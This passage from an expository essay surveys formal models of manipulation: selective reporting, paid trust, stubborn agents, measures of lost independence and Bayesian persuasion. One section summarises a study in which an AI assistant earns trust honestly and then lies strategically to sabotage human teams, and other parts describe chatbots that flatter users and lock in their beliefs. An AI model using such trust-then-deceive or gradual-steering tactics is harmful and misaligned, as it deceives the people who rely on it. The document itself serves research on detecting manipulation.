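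She needs only a rough estimate of his belief. If her guess is off by 0.2, the pull falls from 0.25 to 0.21. She also needs a way to send different people different messages. If she broadcasts 0.52 to suit the sceptic at 0.02, another listener at 0.45 moves by less than 0.007, whereas a message of 1 would have moved him by 0.025. This is partly why private channels are valuable to a manipulator. They also prevent listeners from comparing notes and finding that she has told one she is barely convinced and another that she is certain.

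The advantage would shrink if the man kept a record of the doctor's messages. He could notice that her stated opinion rose from 0.52 to 1 over twenty rounds, always just as his own rose, and suspect that she was watching him. Conf has no memory, so it can't represent this suspicion. To include it, a modeller would have to make the trust weight depend on how her past messages moved with his beliefs.

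### A partisan among honest researchers

Some manipulators ignore their target's belief. Holman and Bruner (2015), in *The problem of intransigently biased agents*, put one such agent into a community of honest researchers who test hypotheses and share their results. The biased agent also reports results, but Weatherall and colleagues explain that its results come from a biased source and favour the wrong theory more often than honest experiments would. Holman and Bruner conclude that this agent prevents the community from ever converging to the truth.

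Holman and Bruner explore two remedies, one of which lets researchers choose whom to trust, so that the network forms as they work. Weatherall and colleagues add that researchers can sometimes identify a biased colleague by comparing everyone's results statistically. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest researchers disagree about whether a treatment works 55 or 45 per cent of the time, and the partisan's trials succeed 40 per cent of the time. If he reports 400 successes in 1,000 trials, his result is more than three standard deviations below even the pessimists' expectation, and both camps have reason to distrust him. Four successes in ten trials would not stand out. This is why Holman and Bruner's simulated researchers do better with larger batches of data when they can ignore results that seem too unlikely.

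This defence is almost the same rule that Gabriel and O'Connor used to model confirmation bias, under which agents tend to reject results that their current beliefs make improbable. A researcher who applies it strictly while holding a false belief will ignore honest colleagues as well as the partisan. Weatherall and colleagues cite a 2017 model by O'Connor and Weatherall in which apparently reasonable rules for discounting unreliable sources lead to stable polarisation. Choosing whom to trust is therefore safer when researchers judge each other by the statistics of large samples than when they judge by agreement with their own beliefs.

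In this family of models, sparse communication often helps honest researchers, but Holman and Bruner found that when a partisan is present, it is best for researchers to be highly connected to each other.

### Selecting true results

Weatherall and colleagues give their manipulator, the propagandist, fewer powers. It can't falsify anything or influence the researchers. It sees all their results but shows policy makers only those that favour the wrong side. The tobacco industry did something similar in 1954, when its research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research.

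In the model, an established treatment works half the time, and a new one works with probability 0.5 + ε. The scientists know that the new treatment's success rate is either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε, but not which. Each scientist who thinks the new treatment is better tries it *n* times per round and shares the results with colleagues. Policy makers do no experiments. They begin sceptical, with beliefs between 0 and 0.5, and listen to some of the scientists. They update by Bayes' rule on everything they receive, including what the propagandist sends, which they wrongly treat as a fair sample.

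A calculation with one set of values shows how the selection works. A study with s successes in n trials changes a policy maker's log-odds by

(2s − n) × log[(0.5 + ε)/(0.5 − ε)].

With ε = 0.05, the logarithm is 0.20. A study of ten trials has 5.5 successes on average, which raises the log-odds by 0.20. About 26 per cent of such studies have fewer than five successes by chance, and these lower the log-odds by 0.61 on average. If 20 scientists are testing the new treatment, the propagandist has about five misleading studies to pass on each round, which together lower the policy maker's log-odds by about 3.2. Each scientist the policy maker follows raises them by 0.20 on average. The policy maker must therefore follow at least 16 of the 20 to move towards the truth on average. A policy maker who follows only ten will become increasingly certain of the falsehood while the scientists converge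 on the truth.

Weatherall and colleagues' simulations with these values agree in direction. Without the propagandist, policy makers lagged slightly behind the scientists. With it, they came to prefer the false theory, though less so if they consulted more scientists. They describe the process as a tug of war, in which average belief in the next round is

new belief = Y_P × Y_S × old belief,

where the propagandist's factor Y_P is always below 1 and the scientists' factor Y_S is always above 1. The side that is winning benefits from a longer debate. If the propagandist is ahead, policy makers are better off when scientists agree quickly, even though slow agreement often helps the scientists themselves avoid mistakes.

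In the calculation, the propagandist is strong partly because policy makers count a misleading study twice if they hear of it from both its author and the propagandist. If they recognised the copies, they would need to follow only nine of the 20 scientists. Weatherall and colleagues also found that the propagandist was weaker when policy makers did not count studies twice, particularly if they consulted many scientists.

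Larger studies help even more. When each study has 100 trials, only about 13 per cent mislead, and the average study is ten times as strong, so following two scientists out of 20 is enough. Adding scientists who run small studies can make things worse if policy makers still have time to follow only the same small number, because the extra scientists mainly give the propagandist more misleading results to choose from.

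A propagandist with money can also run its own experiments, just as an honest scientist would, and withhold the unwelcome results. Weatherall and colleagues find that the propagandist should always divide its data into the smallest possible studies. The next table applies the same formula to a budget of 1,000 trials, again with ε = 0.05.

| Trials per study | Studies run | Studies published, on average | Average change in log-odds |
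|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 450 | −90 |
| 10 | 100 | 26 | −16 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.3 | −1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 | Fewer than 0.001 | About 0 |

Reporting the same 1,000 trials in full would raise the log-odds by about 20. No journal would publish 450 studies of one patient each, so the first row is only a limiting case, but the second row is closer to ordinary practice in fields where small studies are common.

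Weatherall and colleagues conclude that sharing other people's results is often more effective than producing one's own, especially when the problem is hard and many scientists work on it. Sharing costs little, and nobody can dismiss the evidence because of who paid for it. They consider outright fraud riskier and often less effective. Holman and Bruner described an intermediate tactic in 2017, which is to fund honest scientists whose methods or topics already suit the funder. For example, the tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound research linked asbestos to lung cancer, because another cause of lung cancer made it easier to obscure the role of cigarettes.

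A modeller can't infer an aim from this pattern of evidence, because people without one can produce a similar pattern. Weatherall and colleagues replace the propagandist with a journalist who, to be fair, reports one result on each side every round. Policy makers who rely on this journalist still approach the truth, but often much more slowly than if the journalist reported two random results. With studies of ten trials and ε = 0.05, a balanced pair adds about 0.11 to the log-odds and a random pair 0.40. From 1949 to 1987, an official rule required American broadcasters to present controversial topics in a balanced way, and the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue that the tobacco industry used it to get its science on air. A manipulator can thus benefit from someone else's fairness without controlling any of the messages.

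### Paying for trust

All these manipulators manipulate the evidence or opinions that people hear. In *Trust and manipulation in social networks* (Förster, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, 2016), agents repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions, as in DeGroot's model, but each can also exert effort to change the trust weights, which determine whom others trust. Whether an agent does so depends on its preferences, so the model includes the manipulator's aim and costs. Förster and colleagues find that manipulation makes it easier for opinion leaders to emerge, but that the manipulated agent may also gain influence on the group's final beliefs.

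This sounds paradoxical, but a small constructed example can produce it. In DeGroot's model, the final consensus is a weighted average of the starting opinions, and a person's weight in it is their long-run influence. It satisfies

influence of i = sum over all listeners j of (influence of j × trust weight that j gives i).

Ana gives 0.4 of her weight to herself, 0.4 to Ben and 0.2 to a doctor. Ben gives 0.8 to himself and 0.1 to each of the others. The doctor gives half to herself and half to Ana. The doctor then pays for a charm offensive that moves 0.2 of Ana's weight from Ben to the doctor.

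| Person | Starting opinion | Influence before | Influence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Doctor | 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

The consensus rises from 0.43 to 0.53. Ana gains influence because the doctor listens to her, while Ben mostly doesn't, so some of the attention she now gives the doctor comes back to her. Only Ben loses influence, although the doctor never spoke to him. An observer who identified the victim only by a fall in influence would wrongly pick Ben.

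The doctor won't bother with the charm offensive if it takes more effort than a rise of 0.10 in the group's opinion is worth to her, and the network will stay as it was. A model that assumes trust takes no effort to alter will therefore predict more manipulation than one that assumes a realistic amount.

Manipulation can also connect a divided society. Suppose two groups never listen to each other and have settled on different opinions. If somebody in the second group pays for a little trust from one member of the first, and nobody in the second group trusts anyone in the first, the second group becomes the only source group. Under plain averaging, everyone eventually converges to its opinion, and this agreement reflects only who bought the link. Even a trust weight of 0.01 can change the final result, although it may take hundreds of rounds to have much effect. The doctor could also gain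 trust without paying for it by sending messages that the man already believes. The effect over many rounds depends on how trust and belief rise together.

### Manipulators that learn from data

A manipulator doesn't have to know any psychology if it can learn from records of what people do. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) gave an early demonstration in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They used recurrent neural networks, which can learn to predict a person's next choice from previous ones, to create artificial opponents that steer people towards a chosen pattern of behaviour. The opponents succeeded in all three tasks tested, which involved choosing between options for rewards, holding back a response, and making a social decision. In the first task, the software determined the reward before each choice.

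These experiments concerned choices, not beliefs. Someone who presses the left-hand button because it was recently rewarded may have no opinion about it, just as many of Milgram's participants obeyed without agreeing. The study is good evidence that a program can learn to exploit regularities in behaviour, but it doesn't show how much beliefs would have changed.

Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring belief in *Learning to Lie*, where they measured trust. They had 25 teams of three university students play 25 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant. In each round, the players answered a question alone, saw the assistant's answer, discussed the options, and divided influence points among themselves and the assistant. The team's score was the number of points it had given to those who turned out to be right, so players gained by trusting the right source. In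 one chat log, a player who had no idea which of two English counties was correct leaned towards Hertfordshire only because the AI had picked it.

For the first ten rounds the assistant was honest, and it was right 75 per cent of the time. For the other 15 it tried to lower the team's score without the players knowing. In each of these rounds it could tell the truth or lie. When it lied, it backed the wrong answer of the player with the best record so far, relying on the authority that player had earned. To keep the planning simple, Musaffar and colleagues had it answer correctly whenever all three players were right and wrongly whenever all three were wrong.

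To decide when to lie, the assistant predicted how players would divide their points after each possible move and planned several rounds ahead. Musaffar and colleagues compared two ways of making the predictions. One was a small neural network that they had trained on earlier games. The other was a formula from psychological research, in which trust follows a probability distribution with the average

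average trust = (1 + w_s × successes) / (2 + w_s × successes + w_f × failures),

where w_s and w_f are a player's sensitivities to successes and failures. (With several teammates, the model then rescales each player's trust so that it adds up to 1.) Suppose, with invented sensitivities of 1 and 2, that a player has seen the assistant succeed seven times and fail three times. Average trust is 8/15, or 0.53. A lie that the player discovers lowers it to 0.47, and a correct answer raises it to 0.56. The formula treats trust as a limited budget that the assistant has to spend where a lie will do the most harm.

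The assistant that used the neural network, which had no explicit theory of trust, lowered scores significantly compared with the honest rounds (p < 0.01) and significantly more than the assistant that used the formula (p < 0.05). Teams with the formula-based assistant also scored lower than before, but that drop could have been chance (p = 0.12). Musaffar and colleagues suggest that the formula did poorly because it bases trust only on accuracy and leaves out cognitive biases. A modeller who assumes that a manipulator has to exploit named biases one at a time may therefore underestimate one that learns from data.

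No team played all 25 rounds with an honest assistant, so each team's first ten rounds serve as the comparison. Harder questions don't seem to explain the drop, because teams chose about the same mix of difficulties throughout. But an assistant that started making random mistakes would also have lowered scores, and no team played with one. The difference between the two attackers suggests that the choice of when to lie mattered, but it doesn't show how much of the total harm that choice caused.

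As players lost trust in the assistant, they gave fewer and fewer points to the answers it backed, which limited its influence. The decline was clearest when the neural network was guiding the assistant, but Musaffar and colleagues think it came too late to prevent significant harm. Over the same rounds, teams didn't learn to favour their best player or discount their worst. They also relied on the assistant more on hard questions, where lies are hardest to catch. The attack also lowered the scores of language models that were given the game records and divided the points themselves.

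Musaffar and colleagues believe their attack would be largely ineffective in the real world, because it needs prompt and accurate information about who was right. Trivia games provide this every round, while a man taking a sleep supplement may never get it. But they point out that the harm could be greater where feedback is slow, since people would have less opportunity to learn that the assistant is unreliable. A model therefore has to specify how much feedback the manipulator and the target each receive, because the manipulator learns from it and the target can use it to detect the manipulation.

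## Measuring independent thinking in the long run

A friend who shows the man a well-run trial of the supplement may raise his belief from 0.2 to 0.7. The doctor who sells it may raise it just as much with testimonials and reminders of her qualifications. A modeller who looks only at the change in his belief can't distinguish honest teaching from manipulation, and can also miss damage. If his belief is already 0.8 and the doctor spends a year agreeing with him, it may hardly move while his trust in her doubles.

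A man who learned from the trial and a man who depends on the doctor respond differently to new evidence. After a month of bad nights, the first can weigh those nights against the trial, while the second may wait for the doctor to explain them. A modeller can look for this difference in how far a man's belief responds to his own evidence, how much of his final belief comes from the manipulator, and how long he takes to recover once she stops communicating. In a group, the modeller can also check how much people's mistakes overlap.

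### Response to one's own evidence

In a constructed example, the man's own nights, taken alone, would put his belief at 0.2. In each round he combines them with the doctor's latest message:

new belief = (1 − a) × own evidence + a × message,

where *a* is his trust weight on her. To measure his independence, the modeller changes his evidence slightly, leaves her messages as they were, and divides the change in his belief by the change in his evidence. With this rule the result is 1 − a.

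Holding the messages fixed matters because a manipulator may adjust them as the target's belief changes. Suppose *a* is 0.5 and the doctor always states a belief 0.1 above his, so he settles at 0.3 and she states 0.4. Worse nights then lower his own evidence from 0.2 to 0.1. If she keeps adjusting her messages, he eventually settles at 0.2. His belief has fallen by the full 0.1, as if he were ignoring her, but only because she has lowered her stated belief to 0.3. If the modeller holds her message at 0.4, his belief falls only to 0.25. That is half the change in his evidence, which gives the correct response of 0.5.

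The measure can mislead when someone is nearly certain. A contrary signal of accuracy 0.75 moves a Bayesian from a probability of 0.5 to 0.25, but from 0.9999 only to 0.9997. The Bayesian gives the signal full weight in both cases, and both shifts equal 1.10 in log-odds. An average response can also hide confirmation bias, because someone who accepts every favourable signal and ignores every unfavourable one still responds to half the evidence. The modeller should therefore test responses to favourable and unfavourable evidence separately.

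A low response may also be sensible, for example when someone with chest pains gives his own guess a weight of 0.1 and a cardiologist's 0.9.

### The manipulator's share in the final belief

When people influence each other, the doctor can affect someone she has never met. To trace her share, modellers can use a rule that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen introduced in the 1990s. It extends DeGroot's averaging by giving each person an anchor, usually their starting opinion, to which they remain partly attached. Writing xᵢ for person i's belief, uᵢ for the anchor and wᵢⱼ for the weight that i gives j,

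new xᵢ = λᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ + (1 − λᵢ) × uᵢ.

The number λᵢ is the person's susceptibility to influence. When it is 1, the person averages opinions as in DeGroot's model, and when it is 0, the person stays at the anchor. The man in the previous example follows this rule, with his own nights as the anchor and *a* as his susceptibility.

*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) gives the final beliefs in one formula. If everybody either has an anchor or hears, directly or through others, from someone who has one, beliefs settle at

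x = Vu, where V = (I − ΛW)⁻¹(I − Λ).

Here W is the table of weights, Λ holds the susceptibilities on its diagonal, and I is the identity matrix. Each row of V adds up to 1, so its entries show what share of one person's final belief comes from each person's anchor.

In another constructed example, the man has a susceptibility of 0.8 and divides his attention equally between a friend and the doctor. The friend has a susceptibility of 0.5 and listens only to the man. The doctor always states 1. Their beliefs settle where

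man = 0.2 × his anchor + 0.4 × friend + 0.4 × doctor
friend = 0.5 × his anchor + 0.5 × man.

Substituting the second line into the first gives the shares.

| Final belief of | Share from the man's anchor | Share from the friend's anchor | Share from the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Friend | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.25 |

If both men start at 0.2, the man ends at 0.6 and the friend at 0.4. The doctor's direct weight in the man's rule is only 0.4, but she accounts for half his final belief because he passes some of her view to his friend, whose opinion then influences him. She also accounts for a quarter of the friend's final belief, although he has never heard her.

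The shares depend on when the model starts. In Friedkin and Johnsen's theory, anchors are the product of whatever influenced the group earlier, and that may include the manipulator. If the doctor had supplied the man's starting view, the quarter attributed to his anchor in the table would count toward her share, raising it to 0.75.

A manipulator may also face opponents who are just as immovable. *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) divides a society into regular agents, who move part of the way towards the opinion of whoever they meet, and stubborn agents, who never change their minds and could be party leaders or media outlets. In the long run, each regular agent's average belief is a weighted average of the stubborn agents' opinions, and the regular agents' starting opinions have no effect.

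The weights come from tracing influence backwards. A trace starts with one person and moves to somebody that person listens to, chosen in proportion to how often they meet and how much trust there is. This repeats until the trace reaches a stubborn agent. The doctor's share is the probability that the trace ends at her. The same method works for the table above if each anchor counts as an imaginary stubborn agent. A trace from the man goes directly to the doctor with probability 0.4, and goes to the friend and back to the man with probability 0.2. The doctor's share s therefore satisfies s = 0.4 + 0.2s, which gives s = 0.5.

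A person's average belief therefore depends heavily on their position in the network. Consider four people in a line, with the doctor (belief 1) at one end and a stubborn sceptic (belief 0) at the other. The person next to the doctor has an average belief of 2/3, and the person next to the sceptic 1/3. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider two tightly knit groups with a single link between them and one stubborn agent in each. With six people in each group, most regular agents take 90 per cent of their average belief from their own group's stubborn agent. In large, well-mixed networks with few links to stubborn agents, however, each stubborn agent has about the same influence on nearly everyone's average belief.

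The seller's share is a poor measure of gullibility. If she is the only stubborn agent, she eventually converts everyone she reaches, so her share is 1 whether her listeners give her a trust weight of 0.01 or 0.9. Her share also stays the same if a listener becomes twice as responsive to everybody, because it depends only on the relative weights of the sources.

A modeller also can't measure the share with a single survey, because Acemoglu and colleagues show that someone who hears stubborn agents with different opinions never settles on one. In their simplest case, a person meets a stubborn agent at 0 and another at 1 equally often, and each time moves halfway to the opinion heard. The person's belief averages 0.5 in the long run, but at any given moment it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

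Friedkin and Johnsen's model has some experimental support. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites a claim by Friedkin and Francesco Bullo that no other model of opinion change has undergone a consistent series of tests on people. However, Friedkin was assessing his own model. The 2017 tutorial describes the groups in those experiments as small or medium-sized, so the experiments do not show that shares calculated for a large network would be accurate.

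### Time to recover

If the doctor falls silent, the man's belief may return to what his own evidence supports. To calculate how fast, the modeller has to decide what silence does. One reasonable assumption is that the weight he gave her messages now stays on his present belief:

new belief = (1 − a) × own evidence + a × present belief.

Each round then removes a fraction 1 − *a* of his remaining error, which is 90 per cent at *a* = 0.1 and 10 per cent at *a* = 0.9. Removing 90 per cent of the initial error takes one round at *a* = 0.1 and 22 rounds at *a* = 0.9. The difference is more than ninefold because, at *a* = 0.9, each round removes 10 per cent of a smaller error than the round before.

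Other assumptions about silence give very different results. If the man ignores the source once she stops speaking, he returns to his own evidence at once, whatever *a* was. If he remembers her last message and keeps applying it, he never recovers. Recovery time is therefore partly a measure of memory, so a modeller comparing two listeners should assume that both remember in the same way.

Under some update rules, people do not recover just because the manipulator goes silent. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) models people who talk to a flattering chatbot, and its model has two stable states, one of them delusional. A person leaves the delusional state only if outside evidence is strong enough to overcome a barrier, so the useful measure is how much evidence recovery requires. Rabin and Schrag model agents who misread contrary evidence. When misreading exceeds a threshold, some agents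 never recover, so the average recovery time is infinite even if the rest recover quickly. The share of agents who have recovered by a given date is a better measure.

A belief can also persist because it is correct. A student convinced by an honest teacher does not, and should not, return to his old opinion when the lessons end. A modeller should measure recovery only after establishing that the messages gave the listener no good reason for his belief.

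### Correlated errors in a group

A group can correct its members' mistakes if they make different ones. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority vote on a yes-or-no question becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided that voters judge independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. A source that everybody follows can prevent this by making them all wrong at once.

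In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) calculates how strongly such a source correlates people's votes. Each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise judges alone. If the leader and the voters are equally likely to be right, the correlation between any two votes is π². A correlation of 0 means that one voter's error makes another's no more likely, and a correlation of 1 means that they always err together. The constructed table applies this formula to 101 voters who are each right 75 per cent of the time.

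| Probability of copying the leader | Correlation between votes | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Above 99.9% |
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 99.5% |
| 1/3 | 0.11 | 87.5% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 75% |

Each voter is still right 75 per cent of the time in every row, so testing voters' accuracy one at a time would not reveal how often they follow the leader. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only by ignoring the leader and judging correctly, which has a probability of 0.75 × (1 − π). This drops below one half when π exceeds 1/3, and the majority vote of a large group then does no better than the leader. At this signal accuracy, a false belief also grows stronger when the misreading rate exceeds 1/3, because in both cases the chance of receiving a correct signal and not misreading or overriding it is below one half.

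*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits Serguei Kaniovski with showing that groups with the same correlation between pairs of voters can differ greatly in how often the majority is right. Suppose that everybody copies one member on a quarter of questions and judges alone on the rest. The correlation is again 0.25, but a large majority is right about 94 per cent of the time instead of 75.

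A lying leader can escape this measure completely by backing the wrong answer on every question. If each voter copies the leader with probability 0.4, every voter is right with probability 0.45, independently of the others, so the correlation is zero. But the majority of 101 voters is right only about 16 per cent of the time. A modeller should therefore check individual accuracy as well as correlation.

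Adding more voters doesn't remove shared errors, and this also applies to groups of AI systems. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses correlations measured between openly available models from different families. If each agent is right 80 per cent of the time, correlations in the typical range would leave even an infinitely large majority wrong about 4 to 18 per cent of the time, which is 21 to 90 per cent of a single agent's error rate.

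### When trust rises with agreement

So far the trust weight has stayed fixed. A source whose claims fit what the listener already believes can gain trust, and this changes what a patient manipulator can achieve. In a constructed example, the man's own evidence again says 0.2 and he starts with that belief. The doctor's trust weight starts at 0.1 and changes in each round by

0.5 × a(1 − a) × (0.3 − gap),

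where the gap is the distance between her message and his present belief. Messages within 0.3 of his belief raise his trust, and more distant ones lower it. The factor a(1 − a) makes trust change slowly near 0 and 1.

If she always states 1, the first gap is 0.8. His belief rises to 0.28 after one message, but her trust weight falls below 0.01 within ten rounds and he drifts back to 0.2. If she instead stays 0.1 ahead of him, her trust weight reaches 0.9 in about 44 rounds.

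| Round | Trust weight | Response to own evidence | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 40 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| 44 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.72 |

The man loses most of his independence before his belief changes much. If trust stopped growing at some value of *a*, his belief would settle where

belief = 0.2 + 0.1a/(1 − a).

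This is only 0.3 when *a* is already 0.5, and 0.6 when *a* is 0.8. The formula holds up to *a* = 0.875, beyond which she would have to state a belief above 1. After 20 rounds, his response to his own evidence has fallen from 0.90 to 0.56, but his beliefs have changed by only 0.07, so someone who surveyed his beliefs might conclude that the doctor had little effect.

How quickly he recovers also depends on when she stops. If she stops after 20 rounds and *a* then does not change, his error is small and he removes 90 per cent of it in three rounds. If she stops after 44 rounds, his error is much larger and he needs 22 rounds to remove the same share.

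A source that starts with enough authority doesn't need this patience. If the doctor begins with a trust weight of 0.7 and always states 1, her weight dips to 0.65 and then rises, because his belief jumps close enough to 1 for further messages to count as agreement.

All these results depend on a trust rule chosen for illustration. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, with a starting weight of 0.1.

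| Trust rule | Doctor stays 0.1 ahead | Doctor always states 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | Trust reaches 0.9 in 44 rounds | She loses trust |
| Trust rises a tenth as fast but falls as before | Trust is 0.45 after 200 rounds | She loses trust |
| He tolerates gaps of 0.1 instead of 0.3 | Trust stays at 0.1 | She loses trust |
| He compares messages with his own evidence, not his present belief | Trust settles at 0.67 and belief at 0.4 | She loses trust |
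| Trust stays at 0.1 | Belief settles at 0.21 | Belief settles at 0.28 |

The speed is the least certain result. Experiments have found only small gains in trust from agreement, so the second row may be more realistic than the first. With the smaller tolerance, the doctor can still succeed by staying only 0.05 ahead, but she needs about 176 rounds. If trust doesn't respond to agreement at all, the blunt tactic works better than the gradual one.

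Comparing her messages with his own evidence protects the man, even though he still gives her most of the weight. His trust stops growing once her message reaches 0.5, which is 0.3 above his evidence, so his belief settles below 0.5 however small her lead is. Under the original rule, he compared each message with a belief that her earlier messages had already raised, and nothing limited how far she could raise it.

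The example also has only one listener. *Optimal Opinion Control* (Hegselmann, König and colleagues, 2014) studies a campaigner who states one opinion per period to a group and wants as many people as possible to finish within a target range. The listeners can, for instance, follow the bounded-confidence rule. Finding the best campaign was extremely difficult even with very few listeners and ten periods, which is another reason for a manipulator to prefer private conversations.

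### Losing independence without a manipulator

People can become less responsive to their own evidence even if nobody intends it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a group of people and one AI system that all try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, every person takes a new measurement with some random error. The AI combines people's stated beliefs and reports the result, which people then combine with their own measurements. They treat the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their earlier beliefs.

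How much weight a report gets depends on how precise it claims to be, multiplied by the receiver's trust. With N − 1 people, λ₁ for the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ for each person's trust in the AI, the critical quantity is

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

Each time evidence travels from people to the AI and back, its total weight in the group is multiplied by this number. If the number is 0.9, the repeated evidence loses weight with each round trip, and new measurements eventually correct the group. If it is 1.1, fifty round trips multiply the weight of an early measurement by about 117. New measurements arrive too slowly to outweigh it, and the group becomes certain of a false value. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to push the number above 1.

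Qiu and colleagues state their theorem for each person's private average, but that average must approach the truth however people treat the AI. They presumably mean the combined beliefs, where their simulations show the failure. They also point out that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, so a large population does not automatically cross the threshold.

The AI in this model resembles the doctor who stays 0.1 ahead, since both base their messages on what listeners already believe and the listeners don't allow for it. But in the basic model, trust is fixed and the AI has no aim. A listener's response to new evidence also needs to be compared with that of an ideal learner, who after 100 measurements moves only about a hundredth of the way toward a new one. The warning sign is a response that shrinks much faster than the real evidence grows.

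Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 agents, all played by a language model, repeatedly consulted an authority that summarised their own opinions. On all four questions tested, the agents converged near one end of the scale. The agents received no new evidence, so the simulations show a loss of diversity but can't show whether the agents would have ignored such evidence.

The real-world data are mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed records from a site where 167,062 people had used ChatGPT models. Among messages about morality, politics or religion, the range of concepts narrowed over time for users of GPT-4 but widened for users of GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, diversity turned downwards at each of the three model updates they could test. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures of diversity pointed down after updates, but only two of these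 results were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence. People who raise fewer topics may still think for themselves about each one.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) is closer to the example with rising trust. It describes a "trust trap", in which an assistant that fits a user's preferences well earns trust, which leads to heavier use and more influence. The user then stays tied to the preferences the assistant learned earlier. No seller is leading the user towards a chosen belief, so a test for movement towards a manipulator's goal would find nothing, but a test of how far the user responds to new reasons could still detect the problem.

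Other models separate a group's knowledge from its members' independence. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds to DeGroot's network an AI system that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. The paper defines the learning gap as the distance between the final consensus and the average of everyone's original information. If the system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably reduces this gap across a broad range of networks. Systems that learn from local or specialised groups do reduce it. This model always ends in consensus, unlike models with competing stubborn agents, so lasting disagreement would not serve as a warning sign.

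A group can have a small learning gap even if its members don't think independently. If everybody relied almost entirely on a system that gave all their original opinions equal weight, the consensus would be close to the best available estimate, but each person would barely respond to their own later evidence. The group would do well until circumstances changed. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) models this weakness and finds that greater dependence on AI makes the whole system less able to absorb new outside information.

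Accurate AI recommendations can even cause the dependence. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) models a stock of general knowledge that people maintain through their own efforts and that AI systems also need. Once AI recommendations become accurate enough, the model may no longer have a state in which people maintain this knowledge, and its loss then makes the AI less reliable. The result depends on assumptions such as how fast knowledge decays, but it shows that a modeller can't infer manipulation from a fall in independence.

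### How much independence to want

None of these measures should be maximized. The philosophical paper *Why Think for Yourself?* presents this as a puzzle, because a healthy intellectual life seems to include working some things out for oneself, yet for nearly any question somebody else is better placed to answer it. Cardiff University's *The Potential Pitfalls of Thinking for Yourself* (2022) adds that independent thinking can lead people away from an answer that experts have settled on and that is easy to find.

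*The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy* describes autonomy as appropriate reliance on one's own thinking, which a modeller can turn into a target for the trust weight. By the earlier formula for weighing advice, the man should give a trust weight of 0.8 to an honest doctor whose typical error is half his own, so a response of 0.9 to his own evidence would mean he defers too little. If her messages don't depend on the facts, even a trust weight of 0.1 is too much. The difference between the weight he gives and the weight he should give measures his lost independence.

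This translation leaves out part of what philosophers value. *Why Think for Yourself?* argues that working through a question can be worthwhile even when the attempt fails, but a trust weight measures only the effect on belief. Some philosophers think "autonomy" is a misleading name for the virtue, because good thinking consists largely of responding intelligently to other people.

That last idea suggests a further test. Two patients may give a doctor a trust weight of 0.8, one because he has checked her record and the other because of her white coat. They respond identically to their own evidence. If the doctor starts recommending products for commission and the modeller lets both patients find out, the first should lower his trust weight, while the second may leave it at 0.8.

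## Checking whether the listener has to be biased

Suppose a model gives a listener a strong confirmation bias, and a simulated doctor makes him certain that her supplement works. The bias may have contributed little to this result. To check, the modeller runs the same manipulator against a Bayesian listener, who updates by Bayes' rule given his assumptions about his sources. The modeller then attributes to the bias only the harm that the Bayesian listener avoids.

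How much disappears depends on those assumptions. A Bayesian who believes the doctor is impartial reasons correctly from a false premise, while one who knows how she chooses her messages can correct for her choices. The modeller should test both, because misplaced trust can do harm without any bias, and only the test with the informed listener shows what a manipulator can do to somebody who makes no mistakes.

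### A judge who knows what the prosecutor is doing

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked how far a sender can influence someone who reasons perfectly and knows what the sender is trying to do. In their example, a prosecutor and a judge both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but he must by law report everything he finds, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

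The judge acquits everybody if the prosecutor investigates nothing, and convicts the 30 per cent who are guilty if he investigates perfectly. His best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is 30 guilty people and 30 of the 70 innocent people. The judge knows how the investigation works, so an incriminating report raises her belief in guilt to 30/60, or 0.5, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants even though she knows that 70 per cent are innocent.

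The prosecutor has not misled her on average. Her belief is 0.5 in 60 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is where she began. Bayes' rule guarantees this for any investigation, because

sum over all reports s of P(s) × P(H | s) = sum over all s of P(s | H) × P(H) = P(H).

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit on the prosecutor. He can produce any spread of beliefs that averages 0.3.

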